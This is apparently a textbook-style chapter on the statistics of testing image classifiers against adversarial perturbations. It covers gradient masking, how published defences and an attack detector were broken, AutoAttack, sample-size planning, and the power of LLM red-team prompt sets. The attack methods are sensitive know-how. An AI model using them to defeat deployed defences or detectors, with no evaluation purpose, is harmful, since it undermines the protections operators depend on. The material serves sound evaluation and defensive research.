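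Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report the upper bound instead of testing against fixed margins. They say a margin is hard to justify, and a pass or fail at 2 points is of little use to a reader whose limit is 1.5 points. Readers with either limit can use the bound. If each extra point of error costs a company £1,000 a day, a bound of 1.1 points means it can be 95% confident of losing no more than about £1,100 a day. Campbell and Gustafson object that reporting only the interval lacks the formality of an equivalence test, although they accept it when nobody has set a margin.

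Koobs and Koning are right that the bound is more informative, and experimenters should always report it. But the bound doesn't determine whether 1.1 points is small, and someone who has to accept or reject a classifier should decide what counts as small before seeing the result.

The experimenter also has to fix the confidence level in advance. In the example, the 95% upper bound is 1.1 points but the 90% bound is 0.97. Switching to 90% after the run to claim a loss below 1 point would invalidate the guarantee that the bound is wrong at most 10% of the time. Koobs and Koning use e-values to derive bounds that allow for choosing the level afterwards. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

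### When nothing breaks

If a perturbation breaks none of the *n* inputs, the true breaking rate may still be above zero. Suppose the perturbation breaks a share *p* of all inputs in the population. Each input in a random sample then has a probability of 1 − *p* of not being broken, and the probability that none of *n* independent inputs breaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05:

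(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the perturbation breaks none of *n* inputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate of broken inputs, which is about 3% for 100 inputs and 0.3% for 1,000. This is also an upper bound on the error increase, because repairs can only reduce the loss of accuracy. If *n* counts only the inputs that the classifier got right when clean, the rule gives an upper bound on the flip rate.

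The 3 comes from the one-sided 95% level. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7 / *n*, which is why the interval for 500 unbroken images in the previous section ended at 0.7%. The one-sided bound rises to about 4.7 / *n* with one broken input and 6.3 / *n* with two.

When the perturbation turns no correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct, Tango's method gives *z*² / (*n* + *z*²) as the upper bound on the loss of accuracy, with *z* = 1.645. That is 2.6% for 100 inputs and 0.27% for 1,000. The rule of three gives slightly higher bounds and is safer here. With 25 inputs and no changes, Tango's test would conclude that the loss is below 10 points, but a perturbation that breaks exactly 10% of inputs would break none of the 25 about 7% of the time, more than the intended 5%. The exact calculation requires 29 inputs.

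These bounds cover only failures that the experiment's perturbation method would find. If random noise causes no new errors on 1,000 images, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the same kind of noise, at the same strength, causes new errors on fewer than 0.3% of similar images. This limit does not apply to errors that a worst-case search would find.

The European Medicines Agency warns that if a drug trial is poor at detecting differences, two treatments will look more alike than they are, making a false claim of non-inferiority more likely. In a robustness experiment, a weak attack, or a software bug that feeds the clean images through twice, can likewise produce a misleadingly low upper bound on the loss of accuracy. Testing more inputs would lower the bound further without correcting the mistake.

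## Attacks that are too weak, which no p-value reveals

A measured robust accuracy can be wrong because of sampling error or because the attack is too weak. Testing four times as many inputs would halve the sampling error. A weak attack misses perturbations that exist within the budget, so some breakable inputs count as robust. This systematic error inflates the measured accuracy on every test set, and testing more inputs doesn't reduce it.

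The p-values and confidence intervals in the previous sections allow only for sampling error.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 8,130 of the 10,000 test images correctly. One attack, which could change each colour value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255), made the classifier mislabel 163 of those 8,130 images. The remaining 7,967 give a robust accuracy of 79.67%, with a 95% interval from 78.9% to 80.4%.

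They also ran three other attacks and counted an image as broken if any of the four broke it. Together the attacks broke 4,108 images, so robust accuracy was at most 40.22%. The original attack alone had broken only about 4% of those images.

The interval around 79.67% would have run from about 71% to 86% with 100 images, and from 79.6% to 79.7% with a million. Neither interval contains 40.22%, and the larger experiment would look more convincing.

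The other tests fail in the same way. McNemar's test gives a tiny p-value, as it nearly always does for an attack that can only add errors, but that p-value doesn't reveal the 3,945 images this attack missed. A buyer who required a robust accuracy of at least 75% would have accepted the classifier, because the test of that requirement gives a *z* of 10.8.

Even 40.22% may be too high, because a fifth attack might break more images.

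### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the classifier's gradient, which gives the rate at which the error score changes with each pixel. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that raises the error score, moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Gradient masking occurs when perturbations that make the classifier fail exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

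In the example, the cause was rounding. A classifier gives each class a score, converts the scores to probabilities, and picks the most probable class. The usual error score, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. If three classes have scores of 9, 6 and 3 and the first is right, its probability is about 95% and the gradient is usable. If the scores are 900, 600 and 300, the classifier picks the same class, but the next class's probability is about e⁻³⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input.

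Croce and Hein divided a classifier's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. This changes none of its decisions, but it made a previously ineffective PGD attack far more successful.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. It may include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

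Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they studied, rounds each colour value. With ten levels, it replaces 0.68 with the code 1111110000, which has a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. A value of 0.69 gives the same code, so the encoding's slope there is zero. But 0.71 gives 1111111000, so an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can still change what the network receives.

One-step attacks such as FGSM are especially vulnerable to gradient masking because they use only the gradient at the clean image. If the error score bends or jumps nearby, that gradient poorly predicts the score at the edge of the budget. Training can even make a network's gradients misleading. PGD can follow a bend because it recalculates the gradient after every step, but it also fails if the gradient is zero everywhere.

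Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's internal values, was originally tested only with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random runs at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% with a budget of 0.031.

They also list five results that suggest masked gradients:

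| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack breaks more images than a many-step attack | The many-step attack has probably got stuck |
| An attack that can't see inside the classifier breaks more images than one that can | Extra information should not make an attacker weaker |
| An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't break every image | It could replace the image with one of another class |
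| Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations breaks images that the gradient attack can't | A working search should beat random guesses |
| A much larger budget breaks hardly any more images | It allows more changes, including all the smaller ones |

The worked example shows the second sign. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the classifier with an accuracy of 47.99%, far below the 79.67% under the gradient attack. But a classifier that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients.

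### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows how the classifier works. Seven masked their gradients. New attacks that stayed within the limits set in each paper defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

One attack on thermometer encoding used the real encoding to calculate the classifier's answer and a smooth ramp in its place to calculate the gradient. This approximate gradient was good enough to find adversarial perturbations over many steps.

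| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which shifts each image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The third row counts only images that the classifier originally labeled correctly. Adversarial training trains a network to label attacked images correctly, and the researchers could not break this defense. An adversarially trained network without thermometer encoding kept an accuracy of 47% under attack, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

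The original results for thermometer encoding included a sign that the developers' attack was too weak. Attacking the network directly reduced its accuracy only to 80%, while perturbations built against a different network reduced it to 67%.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common flaws in robustness evaluations. Experimenters should state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, plot the attack's success against the perturbation budget, and try different kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients. They should not rely on FGSM, or only on the attacks used in training. Above all, they should test with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence.

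The researchers included each checklist item because it would have exposed a flawed evaluation they knew of, but they describe the list as neither necessary nor sufficient. It is also easy to tick an item without meeting its purpose. For example, a revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist point by point and counts a well-known existing attack as adaptive, although it also includes an attack designed for its own model.

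By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018, but these evaluations could still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, usually with simpler attacks than the developers had tried.

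The k-winners-take-all defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive, so the error score consists of flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient on one stretch does not show how the score changes on the next. The developers had tested the defense with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 steps and estimated the gradient at each by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the image. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

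Another defence tries to detect attacked images by adding noise and checking how much the class scores change. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it could detect standard attacks because they produce images either unusually close to the boundary between classes or unusually far past it. They instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image roughly the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The defence then detected only 10% to 17% of the attacks, depending on its settings, and it detected none once the search also accounted for the noise.

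"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences it studied. A strong ready-made attack may be enough for a standard network, but a network with an unusual component needs an attack designed around that component.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the ready-made option. Croce and Hein designed it so that the experimenter has no settings to tune, since poor settings are a common reason for weak attacks. It runs four attacks in this order:

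| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size, using cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different error score, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients | Up to 5,000 queries |

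Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so only an image that survives all four goes through the full 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The order of the attacks changes the computing time but has little effect on robust accuracy.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the error score or if the best score has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

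The DLR error score avoids the rounding problem in the worked example. It subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the right class's score, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates the result. If the right class scores highest, scores of 9, 6 and 3 give −(9 − 6) / (9 − 3) = −0.5, and scores of 900, 600 and 300 also give −0.5. The targeted version is also unaffected by this scaling.

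No single attack is reliable on every classifier, as these CIFAR-10 results show. The figures are accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
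| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack was the most effective. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is lower than under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. With adversarial training, the three attacks that use gradients give nearly the same accuracy, which is some evidence that the gradients are usable.

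Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining classifier, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, and its developers had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

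Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack left one network with the k-winners-take-all defence at 18.50% accuracy, while the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues left another at 0.16%. The two networks may differ in their settings, but a gap this large suggests that AutoAttack misses many perturbations that cause errors in this kind of defence.

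### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. It ranks models separately for different kinds of perturbation, including changes limited in size for each colour value, changes limited in total (Euclidean) size, and common corruptions such as noise and blur. Croce and colleagues described its leaderboard, with more than 120 evaluations, and its software library, with more than 80 downloadable models.

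According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), each entry shows two figures, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy. If a stronger attack breaks more images, the second figure is lower than the first and is the better one to use.

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since AutoAttack appeared. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's comparison had 59.53% at a budget of 8/255. Ten entries that Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, took from the leaderboard in March 2026 range from 43.21% to 71.07%. This selection omits the best published result, since the 2024 classifier described earlier, whose attacked images people checked, had already reached 73.71%. Even that classifier fails on more than a quarter of the test images at this budget.

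*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but notes that RobustBench lists no ordinary, undefended classifiers for comparison. Someone choosing a classifier therefore can't tell from the leaderboard how much clean accuracy they would lose by using a defended one. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes.

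A classifier's high rank against one kind of perturbation also doesn't show that it is robust to other kinds. When Talluri attacked the ten classifiers under several kinds of budget, their accuracy under the worst kind was on average 23.5 points lower than under the per-value limit. The size of that drop depends on the budgets he chose.

### Planting an adversarial example

If an attack finds nothing, the classifier may be robust or the attack may be weak. One way to tell the difference is to run the same attack on a classifier that somebody has deliberately made breakable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call their version the binarization test. It works as follows:

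1. Take a clean image, and keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
2. Make 999 random perturbed copies inside the budget and one copy at its edge, with every colour value changed by the full amount.
3. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the 999 inner copies in one class and the edge copy in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on this two-class classifier, starting from the clean image. At least one adversarial example exists, because the edge copy is within the budget and belongs to the other class.
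5. Record whether the attack finds any adversarial example.
6. Try a few hundred random perturbations on the same two-class classifier as a control.

They repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. If random perturbations succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy for a pass to mean much. The experimenter can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the edge copy.

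On one defence, the test score reflected the strength of the attack. The defence's robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, 11 of which other researchers had already broken. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13, including the two that nobody had broken.

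The original attack on one of those two defences scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example in 96% of cases. A bug had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Holding them constant and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence tried to detect attacked images, but the original attack did not account for the detector. A new attack that did scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

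The binarization test missed two weak evaluations. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the predicted class instead of the reference label. It therefore sometimes corrected images the classifier had gotten wrong, and those images counted as robust. The test can't detect this mistake because its two-class classifier always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other evaluation, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

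A low score is strong evidence that the attack is weak, but a high score only rules out some faults. An experimenter also can't use the test to correct a result, because with a score of 0.04 the true robust accuracy could be 50% or 1%.

The test caught 11 of the 13 original evaluations, all of which were flawed, so we can estimate that it catches about 85% of weak attacks, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 98%. We can't estimate from these evaluations how often it would fail a good attack. The improved attacks give a hint, since four of them also scored below 0.95 even though they broke the defences, but Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks exist in these cases. The test is designed for networks whose last layer is a weighted sum, and other designs need their own version.

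### Twelve cases of gradient masking

Talluri's preprint, released in April 2026, presents Auto-ART, an open-source program that looks for gradient masking before it runs any expensive attacks. It checks for three signs:

- The average size of the gradient is above 0.1.
- Attacks with and without access to the classifier's internals differ by more than 0.15 in their results.
- The gradient changes too much when the program adds a little noise to the image.

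The program flags a classifier that shows at least two of them.

Talluri reports detecting 11 of 12 classifiers known to mask their gradients, or 92%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 100%. (The Clopper–Pearson method gives about 62% to 99.8%.) The data are therefore consistent with a detector that misses anywhere from a third of masked classifiers to almost none. If it had detected 110 of 120, the interval would be about 85% to 95%.

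Even the wide interval is too optimistic, because Talluri chose the 0.1 threshold so that the program would detect at least 92% of these same 12 cases. A fair estimate would need new cases.

The 12 cases also don't show how often the program raises false alarms, since all of them were masked. The program flagged two of the ten RobustBench classifiers, but the preprint gives no independent evidence that those two mask their gradients. The abstract describes the 92% as the share of flagged classifiers that were correctly flagged, which differs from the share of masked classifiers that the program detected.

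The gradient-size check also has a problem. It treats a large gradient as the warning sign, but in the worked example the gradient was almost entirely zero, so the program could flag that classifier only if both of the other signs were present.

The preprint claims that combining the signs is significantly better than using any one of them, with p below 0.001. But the gradient-size check alone detected nine of the 12 cases (75%), and the full program detected 11. Even if the full program caught the same nine and two more, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.5. Talluri repeated the measurements with five random seeds, which may explain the small p-value, but five runs of the same 12 classifiers are not 60 independent cases.

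## How many inputs are needed

A test on a few dozen inputs proves little, even with a well-chosen perturbation, and adding more inputs can't make up for a weak attack. The number needed depends on the claim, because detecting a change in the error rate, showing that a loss is smaller than a margin, and estimating robust accuracy each need a different calculation.

### The formula for a paired test

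To plan McNemar's test, the experimenter needs two quantities. One is δ, the error increase the experiment should be able to detect. The other is ψ, the expected share of inputs whose outcome changes in either direction, which is (*b* + *c*) / *n*. In the running example, δ is 0.025 and ψ is 0.045. The usual formula, which Connor published in 1987, is

*n* = [*z*(α/2)·√ψ + *z*(β)·√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

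Here *z*(α/2) is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and *z*(β) is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%.

The formula comes from scoring each input as the paired t-test does, with +1 if it is broken, −1 if it is repaired and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the error increase. If the true increase is zero, each score has variance ψ, so the result is significant when the observed increase exceeds 1.96·√(ψ/*n*). If the true increase is δ, each score has variance ψ − δ², and the observed increase will exceed δ − 0.84·√((ψ − δ²)/*n*) in 80% of experiments. The experiment has 80% power when these two values are equal, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

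In the running example, √ψ is 0.212 and √(ψ − δ²) is 0.211. The bracket is 1.96 × 0.212 + 0.84 × 0.211 = 0.593, so the number of inputs needed is 0.593² / 0.025², or about 563. Since δ² is usually much smaller than ψ, 7.85 × ψ/δ² gives nearly the same answer, 565.

If the experimenter used different photographs for the clean and perturbed runs, each run would need about 1,688 photographs, for a total of 3,376. The paired design needs a third as many classifications.

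Pairing also reduces the required sample size on real data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared every pair of five language models on four tasks, for a total of 40 comparisons. The paired formula gave a smaller sample size than the unpaired one every time, by a median factor of 2.15. For each of three comparisons, Kotawala then drew 1,000 samples of the size the paired formula gave and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test was significant in 80% to 83% of them, close to the intended 80%.

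An unpaired comparison can also have too little power because one of the two samples is small and fixed, as when someone compares a new run with an accuracy figure from an old paper. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) gives an example in which the older classifier's test sample was so small that even 100,000 test cases for the new classifier would give a power of only 62%.

### Choosing δ and estimating ψ

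The experimenter should set δ to the smallest error increase that would matter in practice, for the same reasons that apply to choosing a margin. They should not estimate δ from a small pilot run, because 200 inputs are too few to distinguish a 1-point increase from a 4-point one.

ψ is hard to guess, so a pilot run is useful for estimating it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its range. The lower limit is δ, which is the value of ψ when the perturbation corrects no errors. The upper limit is the value ψ would have if the clean and perturbed outcomes were independent, in which case pairing doesn't reduce the number of inputs needed. With error rates of 6% and 8.5%, ψ ranges from 2.5% to about 13.5%, and the number of inputs needed ranges from 312 to about 1,690.

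In the pilot, the experimenter runs 200 inputs both clean and perturbed and counts those whose outcome changed. If nine changed, the estimate of ψ is 9/200, or 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 8.3%. A ψ of 8.3% would require about 1,040 inputs instead of 563, so a cautious plan uses a value from the upper part of the interval.

When the planner fixes δ, as here, underestimating ψ, the share of changed pairs, leaves the test with too little power. If the experimenter plans for 4.5% and the true share is 9%, the 563 inputs give a power of only 51%. Some guides, such as NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary institute, describe underestimating ψ as the safe direction. That is true if the planner instead fixes the ratio of broken to repaired items, because a smaller ψ then implies a smaller δ. A report should state how the planner obtained ψ, as NIVEDI advises, because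 people often guess it badly.

An experimenter can also reuse the pilot inputs in the final run without raising the false-alarm rate, provided that they look only at the total *b* + *c* when deciding how many inputs to add. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) prove this for the exact test in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*. If the null hypothesis is true, each changed item is still equally likely to be broken or repaired, however many inputs the experimenter adds. The pilot script should therefore print only the total. Someone who keeps adding inputs until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result even if the perturbation does nothing.

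A pilot that is too small can lead to a larger test than necessary. Schepers and colleagues simulated a medical trial with a true difference of 15 points and a ψ of 20%, for which 72 pairs would have been enough. When they estimated ψ from the first 15 pairs, the trial used 96 pairs on average. When they used the first 60, it used 79. Power was between 83% and 86% in both cases, but the small pilots sometimes overestimated ψ badly, which made those trials needlessly large.

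The total *b* + *c* doesn't hide the direction of the changes when a worst-case attack can only add errors, because *c* is then zero and the total equals *b*. In that case, the final run should exclude the pilot inputs.

### Sample sizes for common error increases

This table applies Connor's formula with 80% power. The first column of counts assumes that the perturbation repairs 1% of inputs, as in the running example, and the second assumes 5%. The last column assumes that the two runs use separate inputs and that the clean error rate is 6%.

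| Error increase | Pairs, 1% repaired | Pairs, 5% repaired | Separate inputs, per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7,847 | 32,963 | 36,791 |
| 1 point | 2,353 | 8,632 | 9,540 |
| 2 points | 783 | 2,353 | 2,554 |
| 5 points | 218 | 469 | 488 |

Detecting half as large an increase in the error rate takes roughly three or four times as many inputs. The increase is also harder to detect when the perturbation corrects many of the classifier's errors, because those corrections add noise. When 5% of inputs are corrected this way, testing the same inputs clean and perturbed is hardly better than using separate samples, because the clean and perturbed outcomes are almost independent.

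If the test set is fixed, experimenters can instead calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the experiment would detect with the stated power. For 80% power it is about 2.8 × √(ψ/*n*). With a ψ of 4.5%, the experiment can detect an increase of 1.9 points with 1,000 inputs and 0.6 points with 10,000. With 100 inputs, only four or five outcomes would change on average. The exact test cannot give a significant result with fewer than six changes, even if all are in the same direction, so an experiment of this size would usually have no chance of one.

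Connor's formula gives the number of inputs needed for the asymptotic test. The mid-p test needs only a few more, but the exact test needs up to about 2/δ more, or 80 in the running example. This is consistent with the roughly 15% increase that Fagerland and colleagues found.

Software can do this arithmetic, but it is worth entering a known case first. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, a web page that uses Connor's formula, gives 155 pairs for a ψ of 0.45 and a δ of 0.15. The free program G*Power takes the share of changed pairs and an odds ratio instead of δ, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. The odds ratio is *b*/*c*, or 3.5 in the running example.

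These numbers assume independent inputs. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the experimenter should multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two inputs in the same group. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the sample size rises from 563 to about 1,070.

Large groups of related inputs can greatly increase the number needed. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in a ranking based on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of models, 432 questions were enough if every question was treated as independent, but 13,621 were needed after allowing for subjects, because the gap between the models came mostly from a few subjects. The larger number applies to claims about subjects in general, though 432 is enough for a claim about only these 14.

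### Planning to show that the loss is small

A non-inferiority test needs its own formula, because its power depends on the distance between the true loss and the margin. With Δ as the margin, δ as the loss the experimenter expects and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the simple normal method needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (ψ − δ²) / (Δ − δ)²

In the earlier compression example, ψ was 2%, the observed loss was 0.4 points, and the data supported a margin of 2 points but not one of 1 point. If the true loss is 0.4 points, a 2-point margin needs about 480 images for 80% power and a 1-point margin needs about 3,430. The experiment's 1,000 images were therefore too few to test the 1-point margin with that power.

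If the expected loss is zero, a test with a 1-point margin needs only about 1,240 images. Planners often assume zero loss to keep the sample small, and their experiments then fail to support the claim even though the true loss is well within the margin.

### The precision of robust accuracy

For a worst-case attack, the aim is usually to estimate robust accuracy with a narrow confidence interval. The half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the robust accuracy and *n* is the number of inputs. This is largest when *p* is 50%, and many defended classifiers have robust accuracy near that.

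| Inputs | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

With 100 images, a measured robust accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true value of 41% or 59%, so the test may not distinguish a mediocre defence from a good one. Ten times as many inputs make this range about a third as wide. The sample size for a flip rate includes only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly when clean, so a classifier with 80% clean accuracy needs 1,250 inputs for a sample of 1,000.

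An experimenter testing robust accuracy against a threshold has to choose a true value worth detecting. Suppose a buyer requires 40%. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs about 600 images for 80% power if the classifier's true robust accuracy is 45%, and over 3,700 if it is 42%. Attacking each extra image takes time, so limited computing resources may force a compromise between the number of images and the strength of the attack.

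### Power by simulation

Formulas cover only the standard cases. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulating the experiment, which works for any test. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Assume that the perturbation breaks each input with probability 3.5%, repairs it with probability 1% and otherwise leaves its outcome unchanged.
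2. Draw 563 imaginary inputs from these probabilities and count *b* and *c*.
3. Run the planned test on those counts, and record whether it is significant in the right direction.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.

This takes minutes on a laptop and needs no classifier. The result is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities, so Card and colleagues advise trying a range of them. They also suggest estimating the probabilities from validation data. They compared 144 models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and found a correlation of 0.99 between how often two models agreed on the validation questions and how often they agreed on the test questions.

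Power calculated after the run from the observed increase is of no use, because it is just another way of writing the p-value.

### Small experiments exaggerate

Card and colleagues consider a test set of 500 items. They assume that a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, and that the two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of items. Only the new model must then be right on 6% of items, and only the old one on 4%. In a robustness experiment, this corresponds to a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong on 6% of inputs and from wrong to right on 4%.

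The estimated power is about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. Connor's formula gives similar figures of 29% power with 500 items and 80% with 1,960. If the true difference were 4 points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would be enough for 80% power.

When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the true difference. Suppose the expected 50 of the 500 items change. The asymptotic test is significant only if the split is at least 32 to 18, a difference of 14 items, or 2.8 points. The true difference is 2 points, so every significant result with 50 changes overstates it. Card and colleagues found that the significant results in their simulation overstated the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average, compared with 1.1 for 2,000 items. In very small experiments, some significant results even have the wrong sign.

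A researcher who tests noise on 500 images and publishes only if p is below 0.05 will tend to report an accuracy loss of about 4 points when the true loss is 2 points. A second researcher who plans a replication using the 4-point estimate will calculate that 489 images are enough, when about 1,960 are needed, and will probably fail to replicate the finding.

### What existing test sets can detect

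Card and colleagues also estimated minimum detectable effects for tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They assumed a new model would be compared with the best model of May 2020, and used the results of earlier models to predict how often the two would agree. The last column gives the average improvement that published papers claimed on each test set.

| Test set | Task | Items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
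|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

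On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. A test on SST-2 can detect a smaller effect than one on RTE, even though SST-2 has far fewer items. The best model was right on 97.2% of SST-2 and 91.7% of RTE, so two good models have fewer items to disagree about on SST-2, and ψ is lower.

These figures don't transfer directly to a comparison of clean and perturbed inputs, where ψ depends on the perturbation. With the running example's ψ of 4.5%, a test set the size of MRPC could be used to detect an increase in error rate of about 1.4 points. Detecting the same increase takes a larger set if the perturbation changes more outcomes.

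### Rare failures and runs with none

The number of inputs needed grows quickly when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint, applies the calculation to red-team evaluations, in which testers send a language model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and count how often it gives one. Kaur asked whether eight existing prompt collections could detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Because Kaur is the only author and works at a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, the last column below gives a check on the numbers, using the standard normal formula for two separate samples and a one-sided test.

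| Collection | Prompts | Power reported by Kaur | Power by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% |

The reported figures come from 8,000 simulated experiments for each size. The small differences are expected because the normal approximation is less accurate when there are only a few failures. None of the eight collections reached 80% at a harm rate of 8%, but four did when the rate fell to 4%.

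Kaur's estimate of the number of prompts needed for 80% power is also correct. The variances of the two harm rates add up to 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.014875. Multiplying by (1.645 + 0.84)² and dividing by 0.005² gives 3,679 prompts per model, or about 4,670 with a two-sided test.

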